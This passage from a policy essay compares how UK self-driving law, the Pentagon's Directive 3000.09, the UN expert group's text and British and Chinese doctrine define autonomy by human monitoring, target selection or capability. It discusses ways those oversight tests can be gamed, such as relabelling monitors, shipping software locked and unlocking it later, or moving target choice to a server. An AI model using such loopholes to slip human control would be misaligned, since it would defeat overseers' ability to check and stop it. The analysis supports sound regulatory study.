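Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The company must be competent, reputable and financially sound. If the car breaks traffic rules, the company faces civil sanctions such as fines and orders to put things right. The commissions wanted regulators to focus on finding out what went wrong, so that the whole fleet could improve.

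When a car travels without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. It is an offence to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

In return, companies can advertise their authorised vehicles as "self-driving". The commissions recommended making it an offence to describe unauthorised driving automation this way, because drivers who believe the description may stop paying attention. Sections 78 and 79 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* restrict certain terms to authorised vehicles and cover communications likely to confuse people about what a vehicle can do. Tesla had an incentive in California to stay in the lower class. In Britain, a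 maker that does so leaves its customers liable for the driving and can't use the restricted terms in its advertising. The commissions wanted makers to gain commercially from building a car that is safe without anyone monitoring it.

### A remote employee with eight screens

The definition refers to monitoring by "an individual" and does not specify where that individual must be, so it could include an employee in a control room who monitors eight driverless taxis by video. The Law Commissions first proposed that a car could still be self-driving if someone monitored it through a screen without steering or braking. A significant minority of the people they consulted found it odd to treat monitoring from an office differently from monitoring from the driving seat, and the commissions then recommended the same test for both.

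As under J3016, the employee is driving if she steers or brakes from her desk. The Law Commission's *Remote driving* (2023) also distinguishes remote driving from automated driving. If she watches the screens, ready to stop any taxi that fails to notice a cyclist, she is monitoring and the taxis are not autonomous. But the taxis are still driving themselves if she instead responds to alerts when they get stuck, much as a user-in-charge does. For example, a taxi might call her to check whether it is safe to mount the pavement slowly and let an ambulance through.

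She can't look at all eight screens at once. On a literal reading of section 1, a taxi would stop travelling autonomously whenever she watched its screen closely and start again when she looked away. The commissions' own wording avoids this absurd result by requiring the car to be safe and legal "even if an individual is not monitoring" it. A regulator could estimate how the taxis would perform with the screens switched off, though it would need good records of when she stepped in and what would probably have happened otherwise. Many more crashes would mean the taxis depend on her, while almost no change would mean she is an extra precaution and no reason to refuse authorisation. A company would find it hard to get around this version of the test by changing her job title from "monitor" to "assistant".

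The Act defines an "overseen" journey less strictly. Legally, a licensed operator oversees a driverless journey if licensing requirements apply to the operator for that journey. This oversight is nominal, and whether it is also effective will depend on what the regulations require, perhaps including how many cars one employee may handle.

The Law Commission recommended banning remote driving when the vehicle is out of the driver's sight, unless a safety driver is on board or the operator has a special order. For the longer term, it proposed licences, with a separate category for remote driving as an add-on to self-driving, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. That category would suit a self-driving taxi fleet whose staff occasionally drive the vehicles remotely.

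### A safety driver who isn't watching

If an employee in the driving seat of a prototype car is told to watch the road but watches videos on her phone instead, the car's equipment is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it. On a literal reading of section 1, the journey is autonomous because she has neglected her job.

The 2024 Act's wording depends on whether anyone is in fact monitoring the vehicle. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), instead treat the need for monitoring as the test. They describe a car as not capable of travelling autonomously if safety or legality requires someone to monitor it. The 2018 law also used need as the test, since it covered a vehicle that "does not need to be monitored".

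The difference hardly affects liability. Even if the employee's inattention means the prototype is travelling autonomously, it cannot do so safely, so it fails the self-driving test. Without an authorised feature, there is no user-in-charge and no immunity, and the employee remains liable as the driver.

The offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight applies only when nobody is in a position to control it, and a person in the driving seat using a phone probably is. A company can therefore stay outside the authorisation scheme by keeping someone in the seat, even if that person monitors too poorly to make the car safer. The limits on marketing give companies less reason to do this with cars sold to the public, but they don't make test drivers watch the road.

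### What was in force by late 2026

Most of this scheme was not yet operating in late 2026. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, and the consultation on the draft principles closed on September 9. The department still had to consult on the details of the authorisation process. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations*, ministers made the marketing regulations on July 1 and laid them before Parliament six days later.

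The part of the Act on passenger services moved faster. Since May 15, companies have been able to apply for permits that allow trials without a driver. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* reports that the first pilots are due to run for about 12 to 18 months. The government grants the permits, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should have the power to grant the permits itself.

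Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on September 3, under an ordinary private-hire licence rather than one of the new permits. That licence requires a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The rides are not autonomous by the Act's definition, because someone is watching the road with a view to taking over, although Wayve called it the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service. The same software would meet the definition if the driver got out and nobody else watched the road, but it would then have to be safe without a driver or anyone monitoring it. At the beginning of November the drivers were still in the cars, and the full regulations were due in 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers;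 London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*).

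## The Pentagon directive: whether an operator selected the target

The Pentagon classifies a weapon as autonomous if no person chose its target, even if someone is watching it so they can step in. In Britain, that kind of supervision means a car doesn't count as autonomous.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The autonomous category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select their own targets but let an operator intervene and end the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

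| Class | Who selects the target | What the operator can do afterwards | Does it need senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Sometimes nothing | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and stop the attack | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Nothing | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic uses against equipment |

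An operator must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, but the weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has picked, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back after launch. A defensive gun that selects incoming rockets itself is autonomous even if an officer monitors it and can stop it, although that officer has more control over the gun after activation than the missile's operator has after launch. In the terms used for the invoice agent, a weapon's classification depends on approval of the target, and monitoring doesn't change it.

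Even that approval can be indirect. Some homing missiles turn on their seekers only after launch and attack what they find. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it turns on. Whether such a missile is semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how well the crew aims and times the shot.

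The definition also covers quite simple machines. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters, arguably met it in the early 1990s. Recognising a radar signal is far easier than telling a soldier from a farmer, but no operator selects the Harpy's individual targets.

### No human in the loop required

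The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target before launching a weapon that then selects the individual targets. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning someone who approves each attack, although many people assume it does.

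The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness in a 2016 statement, arguing that the right level changes with the weapon's surroundings. That is reasonable up to a point, since a ship's crew facing twenty missiles can't deliberate over each one. But an outsider has no number or test for checking whether a given weapon meets the standard.

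Some of the other requirements are more definite. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The interface must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and testing must include an enemy who tries to fool the system. These requirements apply to both classes, so a semi-autonomous weapon must still be tested.

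### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Labeling a weapon autonomous does bring in more senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before the military puts it into use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

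At the first review, reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps the attack within set limits and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they look for results, including proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets restarts the review process. Like the British Act, the directive classifies machines by human oversight, then requires checks on how well they work before they can be used.

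Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review if they are not intended to have an autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, provided they select only equipment, such as missiles, and not people. Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming a radar, are also exempt.

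These exemptions follow risk fairly well. A gun that defends its own base against incoming missiles has a narrow job and few chances to mistake a civilian for a target. The exemption for mines fits risk less well, because a mine selects its victim with no operator present, which is close to the plainest case of an unsupervised weapon. The directive also excludes cyber weapons and unarmed drones.

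The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 text drops that exception from the waiver clause, but a separate provision still requires the armed services to conduct a legal review.

A programme office has good reason to want the semi-autonomous label. Lawfare reports that before the 2023 rewrite the purpose of the senior review was unclear, and some department leaders treated it in practice as a barrier to autonomous systems. The rewrite added a flow chart and a working group that can advise on whether a weapon needs review when an armed service or agency asks. The directive also calls for officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, but outsiders don't see those documents.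 A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### A drone that could do without its operator

The classification of the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American firm Anduril, depends on their intended use. They can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups through Anduril's Lattice software. According to Just Security, the Altius can carry out its whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", a supervisor who can intervene. That would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius found a possible target, the operator still had to decide whether to attack. An Altius used this way is semi-autonomous.

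The directive defines autonomous weapons by capability, as those that can select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous weapons by intention, as those whose users intend them to attack only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can choose targets but whose users intend it to wait for an operator's selection fits both definitions. The rules on senior review go by intention, so the drone is exempt from review if nobody intends an autonomous mode.

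A software change could therefore move the Altius from one class to the other. If a few lines of code made the drone wait for the operator's consent, deleting them would let it select its own targets, even though its cameras, warhead and ability to recognize targets stayed the same. The risk would also rise, by the number of wrong targets the operator would have refused. The class and the risk therefore change together, provided the operator can see enough to refuse. An operator with a blurred picture and three seconds to answer would be approving targets without properly checking them, like the clerk who clicks through invoices.

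If a drone's code already allows it to attack alone and only a rule forbids it, a change of doctrine is enough to let it do so. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring commanders to get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that would need review. But it puts a drone with a software lock in the same class as one restricted only by a written rule, which is easier to break in the middle of a battle.

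The Pentagon's intended use determines the drone's class, so Anduril's marketing has no effect on it. But an officer who reads "on the loop" in the brochure may expect the drone to attack unless stopped, when it actually waits for permission.

The 2023 rewrite made this case harder by omitting a requirement from the Department of Defense's 2012 text. Designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms had to ensure that the weapon would not select new targets if communications failed. Now a drone that can choose targets when jammed may still pass as semi-autonomous unless its users intend it to do so, in which case it has an autonomous mode and needs review. Jamming is also when a commander is most tempted to let the drone choose, because the operator can no longer approve its targets.

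The two versions also define selecting differently. The 2012 version defined it as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", so whoever gave final approval had plainly selected the target. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds more like the drone's part. The Altius probably stays in the same class, because the directive still lets semi-autonomous weapons identify potential targets as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. The 2023 version also shortened "human operator" to "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, so a program cannot fill the role.

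### The Kargu-2 in Libya

It is hard to find out what an operator did with a weapon already used in war. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, among them the Kargu-2, an attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. Libyan government forces reportedly used it against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between the operator and the drone. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes.

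A drone that has lost its data link may still be attacking a target its operator selected. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck airfields deep inside Russia and could adjust their flight even after losing their pilots' signal, but according to Just Security, the operators had picked the final target groups by hand on their screens. Under the American definition, the Kargu-2 was semi-autonomous if a Libyan operator picked out a convoy before the link went dead, and autonomous if the operator sent it to an area and it chose a convoy there, though the wreckage would look the same in either case.

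Examining the drone's software could prove the analysts wrong by showing that the drone had no way to choose a target by itself, but if it had one, the question of whether its operators used it would remain. STM has described how customers should fly the drone, but customers could ignore those instructions, and STM's public denials are weak evidence because it has a product to sell. The best evidence would be the mission logs, if they exist, and the forces that flew the drone are the most likely to have them.

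So the definition is hard to apply from outside. A state can exploit this by claiming that an operator chose the target, which nobody can refute without records. A capability-based definition would be easier to apply here, because investigators who captured a Kargu-2 could at least test what its software can do.

### Tanks that scatter

The directive lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a group instead of a single vehicle. The 2012 text used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 text defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, and rules out a general class or a model of tank.

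Just Security describes a case that is hard to classify under this distinction. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a tank formation, and 20 minutes later a brigade's drone swarm arrives to attack it. By then the tanks have split up to find cover. May the drones search the area for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation?

If the operator selected those particular vehicles, they remain selected even after they move. But a drone would have to recognise them as the same vehicles, and software usually identifies the type of tank, not the individual vehicle. In practice, the swarm would search an area for any tank of the right model, which is not a specific target group under the directive.

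The operator's selection quickly loses its value as the target moves. In a rough calculation, a tank moving across country at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within a distance *r* = 30*t* after *t* hours, so the area to search is π*r*². That is about 20 square kilometres after five minutes and about 314 after 20 minutes, or sixteen times as much. The swarm might hit any other vehicle in that area by mistake. Limiting the search area helps, but the operator never looked at most of what is inside it.

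In this case the swarm's class can change because the enemy drove away, without any change in software, doctrine or marketing. The sensible course under the directive is for the swarm to break off or seek new input from the operator, since the attack no longer matches what the operator intended. A jammed swarm can only break off. Doctrine could also stretch the category in advance. If a brigade's rules defined a formation as all its members anywhere within 10 kilometres, the same swarm on the same flight would look semi-autonomous on paper. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a group has to be. One way would be to set a maximum age for the operator's last look at the target, which investigators could check against a time stamp.

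### Campaigners, the Pentagon and the case against levels

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, called the 2012 directive in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but objected that it was temporary and that senior officials could waive it. Its own definition, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human supervises it so loosely that the supervision hardly matters. The Pentagon's definition classes all supervised weapons as autonomous, however effective the supervision is, but it sets no standard for how carefully an operator must look at a target before having "selected" it.

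Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 rewrite, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and called the rewrite "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He said the directive sets requirements, and the rewrite was meant to make people inside and outside the Pentagon read it the same way. The text supports him, since it forbids no category of weapon and lets three officials approve any weapon that passes the reviews. Just Security reads the directive as showing that the United States does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, but also notes that the Pentagon has never directly said that it isn't using them.

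Horowitz's defence depends on people following the requirements. The 2023 directive requires designers of weapons with AI to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that officials said the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). This shows that written requirements at the Pentagon can go unmet, though not that any weapon escaped a senior review it needed.

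A few months before the first directive, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy altogether. The board argued that levels focus attention on the computer, when the results depend on how the computer and operator work together. A single mission also contains many functions, and the best division of work between person and machine can change from minute to minute. The board wanted designers to decide openly who does which job at each stage.

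This criticism only partly applies to the directive, because the directive classifies weapons by one function, target selection, regardless of who steers. It also allows for one weapon having several modes. But it still assigns a class to the weapon as a whole, and in the case of the scattered tanks, the swarm moves from one class towards another mid-flight.

### When other software chooses the target

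The directive applies to weapon systems, but the choice of target increasingly happens outside them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the software directing drones should count as a weapon too. Ukraine's Delta system, for instance, merges reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians into one picture. A strike with a single small drone still takes three to six people, so armies at war have strong reasons to hand more of the work to such software. The Pentagon made its own targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme in March 2026.

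Suppose a program on a server picks a truck and sends its position to a drone, which flies there and destroys it, and no person takes part. Taken alone, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon under the directive, because it didn't select the truck. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because no operator selected the truck. The program might not count as a weapon system, in which case the directive wouldn't cover it. Officials can avoid this gap by treating the drone and the server as a single weapon, which the directive neither forbids nor requires.

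CSIS would close the gap by applying the directive to any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. This would make evasion harder, since moving the choice of target from the drone to a server would no longer change whether the directive applies. It might also give the reviewers too much work, because CSIS wants the directive to cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, and three very senior officials could not closely review every update to that much software.

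The proposal would not affect a more common arrangement, in which the program recommends the truck and a soldier clicks to accept. An operator has then selected the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous, whether the soldier studied the video for a minute or clicked immediately.

CSIS also uses a capability-based idea of autonomy, in which a drone receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack itself. It says nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy of this kind in a drone, although Russia has come closest with its V2U. The Harpy arguably met the directive's standard for autonomy more than thirty years ago.

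### Anthropic, the White House and the Senate in 2026

The meaning of the term became the subject of a commercial dispute in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

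The directive's glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous", so each side supplied its own meaning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He defined the weapons by the lack of human oversight, but his objection was that current AI models were too unreliable, and he didn't rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

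Under the directive, a drone that picks its own targets while a soldier watches with a stop button is autonomous. The Pentagon could use it without contradicting its spokesman, because a human is involved. It is debatable whether the drone takes people out of the loop "entirely", so Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed on the wording about human involvement and still disagreed about this weapon after signing. The phrase "any lawful use" would not have settled the matter either, because the directive permits such a drone once the senior officials approve it.

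On June 5, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says people largely see this clause as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

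The memorandum gives few instructions about what the new directive should contain. The directive must respect the chain of command and fit the administration's wider policy, which opposes "undue bureaucracy" but also calls for rigorous oversight. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. A supervised weapon that selects its own targets meets this standard. If the new directive classified weapons by whether someone can monitor them instead of by who selected the target, a drone with a stop button could no longer be classed as autonomous, even though the drone itself hadn't changed.

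A Senate committee approved draft rules on AI and autonomous weapons, including one on human judgment. A statute would bind the Pentagon more firmly than the directive, because the department can rewrite its own policy and its deputy secretary can waive the reviews. But the directive has required "appropriate" human judgment since 2012 without saying how much that is, and putting the same word into law would not make it clearer.

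The 90 days ran out on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 definitions are the latest public ones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department is building a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts together, and wants it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command's mission includes quickly building large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. Officers under such deadlines will have a reason to prefer designs in which an operator formally picks each target, because those designs skip the senior review.

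## The UN characterization of autonomous weapons and its capability-based rivals

Countries have argued at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years about which weapons a treaty on autonomous weapons should cover. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

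The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. As in the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that a supervisor can stop still counts as autonomous, because it finds and attacks its target even when the supervisor does nothing.

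### A person who only sets the parameters

The draft adds that a weapon stays in the category even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Without this clause, a state could argue that hardly any weapon belongs there, because people always tell a weapon something about what to attack. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes how people do this for Israel's Harpy in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). They decide that hostile radars are legitimate targets, compile a library of radar signals and set how close a match has to be. The Harpy then circles over an area, compares the signals it picks up with the library and dives on a match. Without the clause, a state could argue that the Harpy falls outside the category because its engineers identified the target when they compiled the library.

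That argument became more tempting when the chair restored "identify" to the draft in December, after dropping it in May. The definition joins its three verbs with "and", so a weapon might fall outside it if a human takes part in any one of the three tasks. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the chair added the clause on parameters to address this worry, but a few participants in a January consultation thought it inadequate. Sari wanted to keep the clause and delete "identify", with "select" understood to include identifying. He argued that a nominal human contribution to a single task would then not be enough to exclude a weapon from the definition.

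The clause matters for weapons that armies have already used. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years before the article. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the area selected for the attack. If his account is right, the drones selected the soldiers within an area that people had chosen. The clause keeps these drones in the category of autonomous weapons, however carefully people chose that area.

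SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the draft UN characterization would not cover AI systems that only inform targeting decisions, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

### What the word "can" changes

The word "can" in the UN definition brings in capability, while the rest of the definition depends on oversight. An inspector therefore has to find out what the weapon can do when nobody intervenes, even if somebody usually does. Anduril's Altius drone does not need the Pentagon's senior review if its users intend it to wait for an operator's decision. Under the UN wording, it is still an autonomous weapon if its software can choose and attack a target alone.

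The United States had earlier argued for looking at how a weapon is used. Its statement *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) gives the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank, and autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find one. The statement raises the question of whether people are worried about a type of weapon or a way of using it. Read literally, a definition based on what a weapon "can" do would class the missile as autonomous in both cases.

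A capability-based definition is harder to evade, because a state cannot move a drone out of the category by writing a rule that operators must approve each attack. But it also groups a drone whose operator carefully rejects bad targets with an unsupervised one, even though the operator makes the first drone safer. This flaw would be serious if the definition were used in a ban, and less serious in a set of rules about supervision.

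The draft also leaves open what "can" means for a drone that waits for consent only because of a software lock. If only the delivered software counts, a maker could avoid the characterization by shipping the drone locked and unlocking it at the front. But the characterization would cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor if every possible update counted. The draft partly addresses this elsewhere by calling for a legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, though the review applies only to existing autonomous weapons.

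### The wording adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 and kept the core of the definition. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the definition, which now describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be capable of the same three tasks, with lethal results, without its operator intervening.

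The wording had changed from "can" to "is capable of", which if anything strengthened the emphasis on capability. Before the adoption, the chair said for the record that the characterization "is framed in terms of capability" and doesn't depend on a system's purpose or primary function, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. A drone maker therefore could not avoid the UN category by saying that it had designed its product mainly for reconnaissance. SAE International, by contrast, assigns driving automation levels based on the maker's design intent.

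The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", and the chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but Sari doubts it. Under the old phrase, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work, which left out a weather station that merely sends a missile battery useful data. The new phrase could cover a loose network in which one sensor spots a target, a program elsewhere confirms it and the nearest weapon attacks. The parts may change from one strike to the next. Sari points out that states might then have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon.

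The UN's broader wording closes a gap in the Pentagon's rules, which involves a drone that attacks a truck chosen by a program on a server. Under the UN wording, the drone and the server are one system that selected and attacked a target without human intervention.

The final text is less clear about targets that people have picked themselves. It mentions a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. He distinguished this from a category of targets within which the weapon makes its own choice, and a weapon used that way stays within the definition. This implies that a weapon sent against a chosen formation may fall outside it. That is hard to reconcile with the words "is capable of", because the American tank-hunting missile keeps its ability to choose even when somebody fires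 it at one particular tank. The chair told delegations to read the provisions together, but that doesn't settle which takes precedence. The definition also shares the Pentagon's problem with the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

### Britain's requirement that a machine understand intent

British military doctrine on unmanned aircraft set a much higher threshold in 2017, defining an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which could then choose a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". This definition is purely capability-based, because a system that met it would be autonomous even if an officer watched its every move.

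The doctrine drew the line there to separate autonomous machines from automated ones, which follow set rules and therefore behave predictably. The distinction makes some sense, because commanders need to know whether they can predict what a machine will do, and the doctrine warned that the individual actions of an autonomous aircraft might not be predictable. But it also classified every weapon then in service as automated. The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, but it counted as automated because it does not understand intent. Britain could therefore say truthfully, under its own definition, that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

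The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised the definition in its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* It found Britain "out of step" with most other governments, and thought this limited its part in the international debate and made an agreed definition harder to reach. The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to produce new wording within eight months. The government replied that it had no plans to change the definition and would keep seeking agreement at the UN talks. The government has since withdrawn the doctrine.

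A requirement to understand intent is also a poor measure of risk. The Harpy will never meet this requirement, yet it can hit a radar next to a hospital. A language model that turns a commander's written order into a plan of attack might meet it today, even if officers check every line of the plan.

### China's five conditions

China's definition, in an April 2018 position paper for the expert group, combined five characteristics. Two concern missing human oversight, one concerns the ability to learn, and the others concern the weapon's effects. The table applies all five to the Harpy and the Bakhmut drones.

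| China's condition | Harpy | Bakhmut drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It carries enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | Yes, after launch | Yes, by the maker's account |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | Probably, in the original version | Unknown |
| It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situation or target | No, it attacks only matching radars | Arguable, if it attacks everything in the area |
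| It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No | No sign of it |

The paper is usually read as requiring all five, which excludes the Harpy. It also excludes Israel's SPICE-250 bomb, which Sari describes as a step beyond the Harpy because software learns what types of target look like and the bomb matches them to its camera's view. The software learns this before the strike, and the bomb doesn't acquire new abilities in flight. China had bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s, so on this reading its definition left out a weapon it had purchased that was autonomous in the UN's sense.

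The condition that nobody can stop the weapon is the easiest to evade. A maker can take a weapon out of the category by fitting a stop button, even if nobody is watching the weapon or the enemy is jamming the signal. Few commanders would want the weapons that remain, which nobody can stop and which kill regardless of target. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. In the same month as the paper, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Under these five conditions, such a ban would have restricted China very little.

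China's stated reason was that the talks should not prejudge the outcome in a way that might impede AI development. In 2022 it used the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, in contrast to "acceptable" ones that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. This was an improvement, since China accepted that a weapon people can suspend could still be autonomous. But the "acceptable" category included no test of whether the person in control would notice a mistake in time to suspend the weapon.

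### Human judgement and control as a separate duty

The December draft also covers stopping, learning and indiscriminate effects, but in its rules for weapons that already meet the definition. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate. It says the others need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that their use and effects comply with international law, above all the law of armed conflict. It doesn't specify how much judgement a given context requires, and delegations repeatedly objected that the phrase was vague. The phrase is more useful than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" mainly because the GGE on LAWS attached a list of measures to it.

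According to the draft, states should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make alone. They should also set a defined perimeter and restrict the weapon to military objects. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning while operating. People should be able to deactivate it in good time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

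Limits on a weapon's search area, number of attacks and mission length can reduce the harm from its mistakes. Suppose a drone that hunts military lorries mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for military ones, and that there are two civilian lorries per square kilometre. Over 100 square kilometres, it would encounter 200 civilian lorries and make two mistakes on average. Over 10 square kilometres, it would encounter 20 and make 0.2 mistakes on average. If it were limited to one attack, it could destroy at most one civilian lorry, however large the area. A shorter mission would also leave less time for other lorries to drive into the area.

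The drone is equally autonomous in every version of this example, because its software and its ability to attack alone stay the same and only how people use it changes. If the limits were part of the definition, a state could fit a timer or a stop button and declare that its drone was no longer an autonomous weapon. The rules on testing, legal review and command would then no longer apply to the drone, nor would the rule that people must be able to stop it. Keeping the definition broad and putting the limits in separate duties avoids this.

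Lawyers disagree about what human judgement can achieve before launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate the decision to a machine. An autonomous weapon picks its target after activation, so its users must be satisfied when they activate it that every strike it might make would be lawful. Strict limits on target, time and place could make that judgement realistic.

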